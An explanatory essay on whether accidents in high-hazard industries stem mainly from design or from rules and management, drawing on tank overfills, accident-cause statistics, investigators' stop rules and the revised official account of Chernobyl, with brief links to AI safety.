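# Design-based and rule-based safety in high-hazard systems and in AI

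## What design-based and rule-based safety mean

Oil refineries, nuclear reactors, airliners and chemical plants can kill many people in a single accident, and the people who run them keep them safe in two broad ways. Design-based safety removes hazards or builds in features that stop them causing harm. Rule-based safety relies on people and firms complying with laws, standards, procedures, audits and checks. Nearly every plant uses both, but safety specialists disagree about which matters more. Some hold that major accidents come mainly from inadequate design, while others blame badly run organisations, or rules that people broke or that nobody had written. Engineers have argued about this for decades, and people who build and regulate AI systems now face the same question.

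A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not it has yet done so. For example, a petrol tank that a pump can overfill is a hazard even if it never overflows.

### One tank, four safeguards

In October 2009 a tank of this kind overflowed at the Caribbean Petroleum terminal in Puerto Rico. Peter Hunt, a chemical engineer, describes the accident in International Fire Fighter's *Overfilling Tanks*. A ship was delivering more than 11.5 million US gallons of petrol. Operators read the tank gauges once an hour and calculated by hand when each tank would be full. They expected Tank 409 to fill at 1 a.m., but an operator going to take the midnight reading came upon a cloud of petrol vapour. Nearly 200,000 gallons spilled in 26 minutes, and electrical equipment ignited the vapour. The explosion and fires destroyed 17 tanks and damaged about 300 nearby buildings, but nobody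 died.

A firm can deal with the hazard of an overfull tank in at least four ways:

- It can change the design. A small tank has little in it to release. An open overflow channel, with no valve anywhere along it, can carry the excess to a place where it does no harm.
- It can fit an automatic shut-off, meaning a switch near the top of the tank that closes the inlet valve when the liquid reaches it.
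- It can write an operating procedure, such as the hourly reading in Puerto Rico.
- It can commission a yearly audit. An audit is a check, by insiders or outsiders, of whether an organisation does what its rules or plans require. Here the auditor would ask whether operators took the readings and whether anyone tested the switch.

Safety engineers rank such measures in a hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard ranks highest, followed by engineered barriers, then procedures and protective equipment. Chemical engineers use a version with four levels, which Dennis Hendershot of the Center for Chemical Process Safety described in Chemical Engineering Progress (2012). Inherent measures, such as the small tank, remove or greatly reduce the hazard itself. Passive measures, such as the overflow channel, work without any device having to operate. Active measures, such as the shut-off, need a device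 to respond. Procedural measures, such as the hourly reading and the audit, depend on people and management.

The order reflects how much has to go right while the tank is filling. With a small enough tank, almost nothing does. The overflow channel only has to be clear. The shut-off needs a working sensor, a working valve and a sound connection between them. The hourly reading needs an operator who turns up, a gauge that moves freely and a correct calculation. The audit is even further removed, because it can reveal that one of the other measures has decayed, perhaps months earlier, but somebody then has to act on the finding.

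A safeguard can rank high in the hierarchy and still fail. At Buncefield, an English fuel depot, Tank 912 had both a gauge and an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. On the night of 10 December 2005 the gauge stuck, the switch did not work, and the tank overflowed. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) reports that the switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position, and that the supplier had not explained this. So an active safeguard depended on procedural knowledge that the site did not have.

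Hunt describes a plant where an operator had filled a tank by hand for years without trouble. After one small overflow, the plant added an automatic shut-off as a second safeguard. Supervisors then gave the operator other work during filling because they expected the shut-off to prevent any overflow. Devices of that type fail about once in two years. When this one failed, nobody was nearby, and the spill was larger than the first. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2023) published a similar story in which a person made up for inadequate alarms. A review team found that the top alarms on several solvent tanks were set at 99% of the tank height, too high to give warning in time. One person had prevented overfills by watching the levels and limiting each order of solvent accordingly.

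These are single incidents, two of them at unnamed plants, so they cannot show how often people outperform devices. They do show that the ranking is conditional, because an automatic device adds safety only while somebody maintains it and managers keep the safeguard it was meant to back up.

### Inherently safer design

The idea at the top of the hierarchy is linked to an accident in 1974, when a chemical plant at Flixborough in England leaked hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and the vapour cloud exploded. Steven Murphy and Graham Ackroyd write in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the principal cause was undoubtedly the poor engineering of a bypass pipe, but that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less cyclohexane, kept it below its boiling point, or had its control room further away. Before Flixborough, engineers had mostly studied what could break rather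 than how much could leak.

Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British chemical company ICI, took up the other one. In a 1977 lecture with the title "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" he asked whether plants needed such large stocks of dangerous material at all. His approach became known as inherently safer design: a design that removes or reduces the hazard itself instead of adding protection against it. Hendershot lists four strategies for it:

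- Minimise: keep smaller quantities. This is the small tank.
- Substitute: use a less dangerous material or reaction.
- Moderate: use the material in a milder form, for instance diluted or refrigerated.
- Simplify: remove equipment and steps that give people a chance to make mistakes.

Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* uses a tank as an example of simplifying. If the liquid is not flammable, the builder can make the tank from translucent plastic, so the operator can see the level directly and may not need an instrument that could fail. Kletz also separates inherent from passive safety. Fire insulation is passive because nobody has to switch it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not burn is inherently safer because it needs no fire insulation. The distinction is less clear in other cases. Hendershot asks whether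 a reactor vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safer or merely passive, and he thinks the answer does not matter if the vessel suits the job.

Neither man claimed that engineers could design every hazard away. Petrol is useful because it burns, so a refinery can't replace it with something that doesn't, although it can hold less of it. Reducing one hazard may also increase another. Smaller tanks, for example, could mean more frequent deliveries and more hose connections. Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas" and accepted that good design and operation could keep large stocks under control where a process needed them.

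Kletz was also puzzled that firms adopted so few of these designs. One of his examples was Higee, a compact rotating device that could halve the cost of distillation equipment. Plant managers distrusted rotating machinery. Project engineers would not risk an unfamiliar technology for a saving that was small compared with the cost of the whole project. Companies that had reorganised around separate business units often had no central department left to pay for a trial. Kletz, the leading advocate of design, conceded that this was an example of how organisation affects technology. The way a firm allocates budgets and risks can prevent it from choosing a safer design.

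### Four types of regulation

Rule-based safety varies as much as design does, and its usual labels are confusing. The US pipeline safety regulator therefore asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to compare the options, and the resulting committee published *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* in 2018. Cary Coglianese, a committee member, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, explain the request in The Regulatory Review.

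It sorts rules by two questions. Does the rule command a means (do this) or an end (achieve this)? And does it address one contributor to the danger (micro) or the overall danger itself (macro)? The answers give four types, here applied to the tank:

| Type | Common label | A rule for the tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micro-means | Prescriptive | Install an independent high-level switch and inspect it at set intervals. |
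| Micro-ends | Performance-based | Show in a test that the inflow stops before the liquid passes a set height. |
| Macro-means | Management-based | Analyse how the tank could overfill, choose controls, train staff, audit the programme and revise it. |
| Macro-ends | General duty or liability | Prevent releases of petrol, and face penalties or damages if one occurs. |

Management-based regulation requires a firm to run a system for finding and controlling its own risks, but lets the firm choose the controls. This type causes the most confusion. Because it gives firms this freedom, people often call it performance-based, but it doesn't require any particular safety result. A terminal could carry out every required analysis, have an overflow anyway, and still comply with the regulation.

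The committee reviews the strengths and weaknesses of each type in the chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. An inspector can easily check whether a prescribed switch is in place, but the firm has little room to use something better. A rule that requires a result lets the firm choose its method, but it works only if somebody can measure the result reliably. Management-based rules suit dangers that differ from site to site and that the regulator cannot know in advance. They also need inspectors who can judge a firm's plans, and small firms may lack the staff to write good ones. Liability applies directly to the harm, but a firm may believe that the accident will never happen, or expect bankruptcy to limit what it pays, so the prospect of a lawsuit is weak protection on its own against a tank that can wreck a neighbourhood.

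In practice, regulators combine the types. The committee gives examples from pipelines. Corrosion is well understood, so the American regulator requires operators to fit cathodic protection, a low-voltage current that prevents rust on buried steel. It sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure but lets the designer choose the steel and wall thickness. The risk of farmers and builders digging into pipes varies by place, so operators must join a call-before-you-dig system and write a damage-prevention programme for their own route. For offshore installations, Britain also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe for its stated use and environment.

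The committee found that claims about which type works best are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking, a judgement it repeats in its *Summary Assessment*. This is partly because disasters are so rare that a change in their probability seldom shows up in incident data, and records of near misses may not exist. The committee's case studies of pipeline or offshore oil and gas regulation in four countries show how regulators mix the types, but they do not measure how many accidents each type prevents.

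One advantage of design is that some of its benefits are clear without accident statistics. For example, petrol that is not on a site cannot burn there. But estimating how many disasters a better design would have prevented takes empirical evidence, usually investigators' counts of causes.

### Three positions on where accidents come from

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the most developed case for putting design first. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) begins by separating safety from reliability. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. She argues that accidents can happen even when every part works, though engineers often assume otherwise.

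Her central example is the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent to Mars. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications. The fault lay in how they interacted, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash. Safety and reliability can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank, for example, bursts less often but at a higher pressure, which may do more damage.

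Leveson concludes that engineers must look for hazards in the whole system and control them during design. Her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* list common failings, including safety efforts that start too late and focus on compliance instead of building in safety. In her method for finding hazards, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts examine how each control action in a system could be unsafe.

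In Nancy Leveson's argument, "design" includes the operator's workplace, the management and the regulator as well as the hardware. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies her lessons to AI, therefore rejects the idea that technical choices about a model alone can make an AI system safe. This broad definition makes the position more realistic but also harder to test, because almost any accident can count as a design error if the organisation is part of the design.

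A rival position holds that accidents come from organisations. Buncefield is a strong case for it, because the tank had a shut-off, and a drawing of the tank would not have shown the problems with how the site was run. According to an account published by IChemE, the British institution for chemical engineers, staff had stopped logging regular faults, tanks had run for months without working switches, and the site had fitted a new type of switch without assessing the change. The maintenance contractor had scored well in a site evaluation that checked whether its workers wore the right protective equipment.

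Some researchers study high-reliability organisations (HROs), which run hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its dangers would suggest. Leveson objects that these researchers, like engineers, confuse reliability with safety, since an organisation can reliably do the wrong thing. She disagrees more sharply with resilience engineers, who hold that any design is incomplete and that operators constantly adjust their work to fill the gaps. Leveson thinks a system that needs such adjustments is one its designers have not finished designing. The blog Surfing Complexity, which compares the two views, describes reliance on human adaptation as both dangerous and inevitable. It traces the dispute to how far engineers can predict a complex system's behaviour before it runs. That explanation seems right. Engineers can predict a great deal about how a single tank will behave, so the case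 for design is strong there.

The other rival position blames broken or missing rules. Control Global's *Prevent Tank Farm Overfill Hazards* cites the Buncefield operators' habit of "working to alarms" as an example of poor discipline. They relied on the high-level alarm to know when to stop a routine fill. API 2350, an industry standard for tanks, forbids using the protective devices this way. The standard is American and the depot was British, so the comparison shows a bad practice but does not establish that the operators broke a rule binding on them. The Puerto Rico explosion offers better evidence for missing rules.

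### Where design and rules overlap

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated that explosion. It found that the float gauge was the only system the terminal used to avoid overfilling a tank, and that an independent alarm or an automatic shut-off would most probably have prevented the release. The cover of its final report, *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015), lists the lack of independent safeguards under "regulation gaps". According to its *Board Action Report* (2025), the board also judged that the environmental regulations covering such terminals did not robustly protect the public from explosions after an overfill. The missing safeguard was therefore both a design fault and the result of a missing rule, and which of these an investigator names first depends on how far back they trace the causes.

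The board's remedy also combined the two approaches, proposing a prescriptive rule requiring a design feature. It recommended that the federal workplace-safety and environmental agencies require automatic overfill protection, according to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Caribbean Petroleum explosion, makes recommendations*. Once a terminal installs it, stopping the flow no longer depends on an operator's hourly round, but the device still needs testing, and someone has to require the tests.

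A rule can also permit the weaker safeguard. *Consider robust tank overfill prevention*, in Hydrocarbon Processing, quotes the 1993 edition of NFPA 30, the American fire code for flammable liquids, which let a firm choose between two safeguards. The firm could fit a high-level detector independent of the tank's gauge, or have staff on the premises read the gauges at frequent intervals and stay in contact with the supplier. The code thus accepted a procedure in place of a device, although the hierarchy of controls ranks devices higher. A terminal that chose the staff option complied with the code but could still have nothing on the tank to stop the flow if a reading went wrong.

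## How often investigators trace accidents to design

Engineers who put design first often say that about 60% of accidents have their root cause in design. Kinnersley and Roelen (2007) checked this claim and found somewhat lower figures, 51% for aviation and 46% for nuclear power. They could not produce a figure for rail.

Other researchers have reported shares from 22% to 79%. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between industries, but much of it comes from how they counted. They had to decide what to call design, whether it had to be the main cause or could be one of several, and which accidents to include.

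### The main cause, or one of several

In *Out of control* (2003), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which a control system failed. A control system consists of the sensors, logic and valves or motors that keep a machine within its limits. HSE sorted the incidents by the phase of the system's life in which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the shares: inadequate specification 44%, changes after commissioning 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

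A specification states what a system must do, so an error there, like the one behind the Mars Polar Lander crash, comes before anyone has designed a circuit or written any code. Counting specification as part of design brings design's share to 59%. That share is high, but the sample is small, and 44% of it is only 15 incidents. HSE looked only at control-system failures, which excludes accidents in which the controls worked and something else went wrong. It also carried the analysis over unchanged from the booklet's 1995 edition, so the incidents are more than 30 years old.

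*Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents* (Kidam and Hurme, 2012) reports that design is the primary cause of 56% of accidents on average. This average comes from only two studies, a 2001 survey by the process-industry consultant I. M. Duguid (52%) and a 2003 HSE publication (59%) that almost certainly covers the 34 control-system incidents discussed above. Kidam and Hurme also report that design contributed to 71% of the HSE incidents, 12 percentage points more than the share in which it was the primary cause.

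Kidam and Hurme examined 284 accidents at chemical plants and found at least one design error in 224, or 79%. Their earlier analysis put design at about 25% of all contributors. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of accidents and the second a share of contributors. If every accident had four contributors and one was always a design error, design would contribute to 100% of accidents but make up 25% of contributors.

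### What counts as design

Kidam and Hurme used a definition from 1975, under which a design error has occurred if people change the design or the operating procedures after the incident. They read accident reports in the Failure Knowledge Database, which academics maintain, and counted an error wherever a report recommended such a change. They left out recommendations about human and organisational failings.

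This rule is broad, since about 41% of the changes concerned things other than hardware, such as equipment settings, manuals and emergency plans, some of which belong on the procedural level of the hierarchy of controls. Under this rule, the remedy also determines the cause. If an operator overfills a tank and the investigators recommend an alarm, the accident counts as a design error, even if they chose the alarm only because it was cheap. Kidam and Hurme acknowledge that their sample also raised the share attributed to design, because they selected accidents involving main equipment such as reactors, tanks and pipes.

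The timing of the errors is more informative than the 79%. The researchers assigned each of the 526 errors they found to the phase in which designers made the final decision. Research and development accounted for 5%. Preliminary engineering, in which designers choose the process and its operating conditions, accounted for 22%. Basic engineering, in which they specify equipment and materials, and detailed engineering, in which they prepare the plant for construction, accounted for 32% each. Construction and start-up accounted for 5%, and later modifications for 4%.

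Most errors thus arose after the early choices that Kletz considered most important, such as which substances to use and under what conditions. But an early error can lead to several later ones. If chemists misjudge how two substances react, engineers may then choose the wrong materials and install too little protection. Kidam and Hurme argue that errors in these fundamental choices are more severe, so simply counting errors probably understates the importance of the early phases.

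Driscoll, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *The Role of Design Issues in Work-Related Fatal Injury in Australia*, used a much narrower rule. They counted a death as design-related only if it would not have happened without some feature of the equipment or structure, and if somebody could realistically have been expected to change that feature. They applied this rule to 210 deaths from coroners' records for 2000 to 2002, after excluding road, air and rail crashes and medical accidents. Design was definitely or probably involved in 77 deaths (37%), possibly involved in 29 (14%) and unlikely to be involved in 61 (29%). The researchers could not tell for the remaining 43 (20%), nearly always because the police or coroner had written too little.

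The 37% is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess. The share would be 71% if every possible and undecidable case had involved design. At least two of the three coders read each case, and they agreed on 83% of cases before discussion. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.63.

The type of accident mattered at least as much as the rule. Design was involved in 24 of 27 deaths from machinery and fixed plant, but in only 5 of 30 deaths from ladders, hand tools and other unpowered equipment. An economy with more factory work and less ladder work would have a higher share of deaths involving design, even if its designers were just as good.

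These were mostly deaths of single workers. The widest sample of large accidents is in *Learning from major accidents to improve system design*, by Moura, Beer and colleagues. They read investigation reports on 238 major accidents in refineries, offshore platforms, nuclear plants, aviation and other industries, and recorded which of 53 factors were present in each. Design failure was the most common factor, present in 157 accidents (66%), slightly ahead of inadequate quality control (60.5%) and inadequate task allocation (60.1%).

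*Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) gives the lowest figures. Duguid assigned codes for causes and responsibilities to 1,000 incidents. One code was inadequate design for safety, for example the absence of an alarm or shutdown that other plants already used. It applied to 49% of incidents from 1940 to 1969 but only 22% of those from 2000 to 2005. Over the same span, the share with inadequate written procedures rose from 31% to 44%. The exact size of these changes is uncertain because the first and last periods contain fewer than half as many incidents as each decade between them, but the design code did not apply to a majority of incidents in any period. Duguid's 2001 survey found design to be the primary cause in 52% of cases, so he must have defined design more broadly there.

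Together, the studies support the claim that design contributes to a large share of serious accidents, often more than half. They give less support to the claim that most accidents begin in design, because deciding where an accident began requires someone to rank its causes.

### Management systems as the underlying cause

Specialists in process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, usually rank them differently. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) traces how this view took hold. European rules of the early 1980s focused on technical controls. When catastrophes continued, regulators and industry concluded that deficient management systems were the root cause of most of them. According to guidance on the Seveso II Directive, the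 European Union's 1996 law on major-accident hazards, management failures had contributed to over 85% of reported accidents.

Taylor, May and colleagues (2018) reached a similar view in *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* after studying twelve accidents, including Buncefield. They grouped the recurring organisational failings under ten themes, such as leadership, training and contractor management, and found weak safety leadership before nearly all the accidents.

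The shares for management (85%) and design (66% or 79%) can add up to more than 100% because serious accidents usually need several things to go wrong together, and an accident can be counted under each of them. Of the 238 accidents that Moura and colleagues coded, only 29 had causes from just one of their three groups, which were people, technology and organisation. They classed design failure as an organisational factor, along with maintenance and quality control, so the 66% of accidents with a design failure are included in the 95% with organisational factors.

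One of their cases is a refinery fire in the United States that the CSB investigated. Before workers could remove a pump for repair, an operator had to close a valve. He turned the valve's wrench until it stood at right angles to the pipe, which normally means closed but on this valve meant open. A mechanic who had to confirm the isolation also looked at the wrench, and locked the valve in position as the procedure required. The operator then noticed that an indicator on the valve showed it as open, but he went to fetch his tools anyway. Flammable material escaped and exploded, injuring six employees.

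The collar holding the wrench had a design fault: it was square, so it could go on in any position. There were also management faults. The plant had earlier replaced a gear-operated mechanism with the wrench without working through what the change meant for safety, and it had issued 23 work orders for similar pump-seal failures without finding out why the seals kept failing. A designer and a management specialist who read the file will therefore correctly trace the accident to different causes.

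The two kinds of fault also overlap. Duguid estimates that an adequate hazard and operability study (HAZOP) would have caught 70% of the design errors in his database. In a HAZOP, a team works through a plant's drawings and asks how each flow, pressure or temperature could go wrong. When a design error is missed, it is therefore often also because managers failed to hold this review or held it badly.

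Moura and colleagues go further and argue that design failures strongly influence human error, because 73% of the accidents with an erroneous action also had a design failure. But their totals imply that about 57% of the accidents without an erroneous action also had a design failure, so the link is weaker than 73% alone suggests. The evidence is also limited because the same reader coded both factors from the same report.

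### How investigators arrive at a cause

An investigator usually traces a chain of events back from the harm by asking why each one happened. At the refinery, the fire followed a release through an open valve. The valve was open because of a misleading wrench, which resulted from a change that nobody had assessed. An investigator could also ask why the plant had no proper check on such changes, and then why no inspector had noticed.

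Nothing in a chain of causes marks where to stop, so investigators need a stop rule, an explicit or unspoken test for ending the search. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes investigators stopping when they reach a familiar kind of event, a departure from a standard, or something they know how to correct, or when the evidence runs out. Human error is a common stopping place because it is harder to find out why a person did something than why a pipe cracked. Taylor and colleagues criticise investigations that conclude that staff were not competent enough but do not ask why.

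Investigators who record only "operator error" have stopped too early, because different errors need different remedies. HSE's *Accident investigation* distinguishes two operators who use the wrong control. One meant to use the right control but reached for its neighbour, a slip that moving or reshaping the controls may solve. The other believed the wrong control was the right one, a mistake that needs a different remedy.

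Investigators also lean towards causes that they can fix. HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook for firms, ends its four-step process with identifying control measures and carrying out an action plan. This is sensible for a firm that wants to avoid a repeat. But a site manager can rewrite a procedure within a week and cannot redesign another company's valve, so investigators are more likely to report the procedure as the cause.

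Hindsight adds a further distortion. After the refinery fire, the indicator that showed the valve as open looks decisive, but beforehand it contradicted the wrench, which both men trusted. Design faults also look more obvious afterwards. Moura and colleagues point out that the flood defences at the Fukushima nuclear plant had been inadequate for decades before the accident, and that the Airbus A330's speed sensors had an icing problem for about eight years before the Rio–Paris crash of 2009. Other plants and aircraft have faults that nobody investigates because the conditions that would expose them never arise. The 1975 definition of a design error relies on hindsight the most, because it counts a design as an error when people change it after an accident.

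Even official investigators can rank the causes differently when they look again, as the international experts did in their revised report on Chernobyl.

Leveson advises investigators to stop looking for a root cause. Her method for analysing accidents, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), is the counterpart of STPA, which finds hazards in advance. Analysts begin with the hazard and the limits that should have kept it under control. They then map who or what was responsible for enforcing those limits, from equipment and operators up to managers and regulators. For each, they ask what it was supposed to do, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given the information available at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses that affected the whole system, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed, and recommend improvements.

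Analysts applying CAST to the refinery accident would explain why two people trusted the wrench, why the procedure let the mechanic rely on it, and why the plant had no step that would have caught the new collar. They would not choose between the collar, the operator and the unassessed change. The method directly addresses hindsight and stopping too early, but analysts still have to set a boundary, though a wider one, when they decide how far up the organisation to go. And because CAST does not name one main cause, its results cannot supply the percentages that people quote when they argue about design.

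### One hundred invented accidents under two stop rules

An investigator's stop rule, which sets when to stop looking for earlier causes, can greatly affect how often they trace accidents to design. Suppose a country has 100 chemical-plant accidents in a year, and two inspectors, Anna and Ben, agree on every fact about them. Anna works backwards from each accident and stops at the first human error she finds. Ben does the same, but if an operator or maintenance worker made the error, he also asks whether the equipment made it likely. If it did, he records design as the cause.

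| Accidents | What happened | Anna's cause | Ben's cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | An operator opened the wrong one of two identical, unlabelled valves. | Operator | Design |
| 25 | A seal failed because the crew had missed its replacement date. | Maintenance | Maintenance |
| 20 | A pipe corroded because the designer had chosen the wrong steel. | Design | Design |
| 15 | An operator ignored a clear alarm to save time. | Operator | Operator |

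Anna reports that design caused 20% of accidents and operators caused 55%. Ben reports 60% for design and 15% for operators. They have the same information, and neither has made a mistake.

A third inspector could keep tracing each accident back until reaching a decision by managers. Suppose managers had cancelled the design review in 50 of Ben's 60 design cases, postponed the seal replacement in all 25 maintenance cases, and known about the ignored alarms in 10 of the last 15. That inspector would attribute 85% of the accidents to management and 10% to design. This is roughly how European officials and chemical engineers can report such different figures for similar accidents.

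### Why a share of causes does not show which remedy works best

Even if everyone adopted Ben's rule, his 60% would not show that money spent on design prevents the most accidents. The number of accidents a remedy prevents is the number it applies to, times the share of sites it reaches, times how often it works there, minus any new accidents it causes.

Suppose the invented firms can afford only one of two remedies. The first is a new valve that nobody can confuse with its neighbour. It would prevent 40 accidents a year if every plant had it, but firms can fit it only in new plants, which make up a tenth of sites, so it prevents 4. The second is a stricter check on seal replacement. It applies to only 25 accidents a year, but firms can introduce it everywhere and it works four times in five, so it prevents 20. At first, then, the remedy for the less common cause prevents more accidents.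 Thirty years later, when firms have replaced most of the old plants, the valve may prevent nearly 40 accidents a year, while the check will still work only if crews keep doing it.

Some remedies don't match any cause on the list. Neither Anna nor Ben recorded "too much flammable liquid on site", because the quantity did not start any of the accidents. Yet keeping less on site, the lesson of Flixborough, would make many of the fires smaller. Tables of causes also usually give every accident the same weight, regardless of the harm. Moura and colleagues studied 238 accidents, and all 1,539 recorded deaths occurred in 67 of them.

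Some investigators instead classify accidents by what would have prevented them. In SOE's *Safety first*, a trade-press article, the HSE inspector Steve Shaw describes a study of around 100 serious incidents, all with more than one cause. He said 75% were within the control of the firm or person legally responsible, and that isolating the plant or machinery would have prevented 30% of those, or about 22.5% of the total. This is more useful to a safety manager deciding which precautions to take, though the estimate assumes that workers would have isolated the machinery every time.

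The management view has had a larger test, because governments wrote it into law. In 1992 the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, issued a rule requiring firms to run a process-safety management programme. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, OSHA projected that by the sixth to tenth years the rule would cut the risk by 80% and avoid 264 deaths a year. But US reports for 1995 to 1999 showed no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries, and in Europe the number of major accidents stayed roughly constant.

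The American data are a weak test because they end only a year or two into the period for which OSHA had projected the 80%. The European data cover 10 to 20 years, so they are harder to dismiss, although better reporting could have hidden some improvement. Rosenthal and colleagues consider two explanations, that management systems matter less than people believed or that the rules did not give firms effective systems. They favour the second and suspect that many firms, perhaps most, have no effective system.

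They may well be right, but their suspicion weakens the 85% figure on which the European law relied. If most firms have poor management systems, most accidents will happen at those firms, whether or not the systems make much difference. Similarly, if half of all plants have a confusing valve, finding one in half of all accidents is little evidence that the valve contributes to them.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to look at plants that did not have accidents. Rosenthal and colleagues propose comparing sites that reported an accident with sites that did not, among the roughly 15,000 American facilities covered by the environmental regulator's accident-reporting rule. This could show which weaknesses make an accident more likely, and by how much.

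## Chernobyl: one accident, two official explanations

The experts who explained the Chernobyl accident changed their account mainly because they received new facts, some of which Soviet officials had left out the first time. This differs from the example of Anna and Ben, the invented inspectors, who named different causes from the same facts.

The accident destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died in the first months, and 135,000 people had to leave their homes. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which published the group's first explanation of the accident as INSAG-1, *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), and its revision as INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl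 Accident* (1992). INSAG-7 reprints the findings of a commission that the Soviet nuclear regulator set up in 1990 under N. A. Shteynberg. The regulator had some interest in blaming the reactor's designers, but the commission criticised the regulator as well.

### How the reactor exploded

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a reactor type found only in the Soviet Union. Water boiled as it flowed up through 1,680 fuel channels, and the steam drove two turbines. Graphite around the channels kept the chain reaction going by slowing the neutrons. Control rods absorbed neutrons to reduce or stop the reaction.

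The water also absorbed some neutrons. When more of it turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up and the extra heat boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. Hotter fuel slows the reaction, and at high power this outweighed the effect of the steam. Below about 20% of full power, the steam's effect was stronger, so a rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

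That night the staff were testing a safety feature. If the station lost its outside electricity, the cooling pumps would have no power until diesel generators started. Engineers hoped that a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the pumps until then. Earlier tests had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly. The staff planned to lower the reactor's heat output from its full 3,200 megawatts (MW) to between 700 and 1,000 MW, then cut off the turbine's steam.

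The staff began lowering the power early on 25 April, but the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power until late evening. At 0:28 on 26 April, while an operator was switching between automatic control systems, the power collapsed to about 30 MW. A reactor at reduced power accumulates xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. To raise the power to even 200 MW, the operators had to pull out most of the control rods. They also ran eight main cooling pumps instead of the usual six. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below its boiling point, so a small rise in power would have produced a lot of steam near the bottom of the core.

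At 1:23:04 the staff cut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps ran on electricity from the turbine and slowed down with it. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, which sends the control rods into the core. Nobody has established why he pressed it then.

The rods at first sped up the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod descended, the graphite displaced this water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. Engineers call this a positive scram (a scram is an emergency shutdown). The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, but three seconds after the button was pressed the power had passed 530 MW. Fuel broke up, channels burst, and the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, severing the remaining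 channels.

INSAG first thought that steam had started the power rise about ten seconds before the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. The Shteynberg commission found no such rise in the instrument records and concluded that pressing the button started the accident. In 1992 INSAG judged that the control rods were probably decisive but that it might never be possible to know for certain. The institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods' effect alone was too small to damage the fuel. The commission rejected this because such models are very sensitive to their starting data. In one model, a 20% variation in the initial power distribution changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached breaking point from 5 to 40.

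### What INSAG withdrew and what it kept

In 1986 INSAG called the operators' errors and violations "the major factors contributing to the accident" and described the violations as wilful. It did not ignore the reactor. It explained the positive void coefficient and criticised the heavy reliance on correct operator action. But it treated the design mainly as something that had amplified the operators' errors. By 1992 it had withdrawn much of the case against them:

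| What happened | INSAG-1 | INSAG-7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reactor ran below 700 MW | Procedures forbade this | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Operators used all eight main pumps | The high flow broke procedures | No document forbade using eight pumps, but some exceeded their flow limits |
| Operators blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | A crucial violation, because this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
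| Operators disconnected the emergency cooling | It breached a safety principle but did not cause the accident | The chief engineer could authorise this and did; it did not affect the accident |
| Power fell to 30 MW | Operator error | Cause unclear; the control system may have failed |

The most important reversal concerns the blocked shutdown. An automatic shutdown would have inserted the same rods, so the safeguard that the operators supposedly disabled could have set off the same explosion.

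Three criticisms of the operators stood. They withdrew the control rods too far. The rules required them to shut down if the operating reactivity margin, which measures the rods' absorbing capacity in the core, fell to the equivalent of 15 rods, and a later reconstruction put it at 8. They also ran some pumps too fast. INSAG most strongly condemned their decision to change the test on the spot and go ahead at 200 MW when they could not reach the planned 700 MW. INSAG added that with nearly all the rods fully out, the emergency shutdown would have been weak even if the rods had been well designed.

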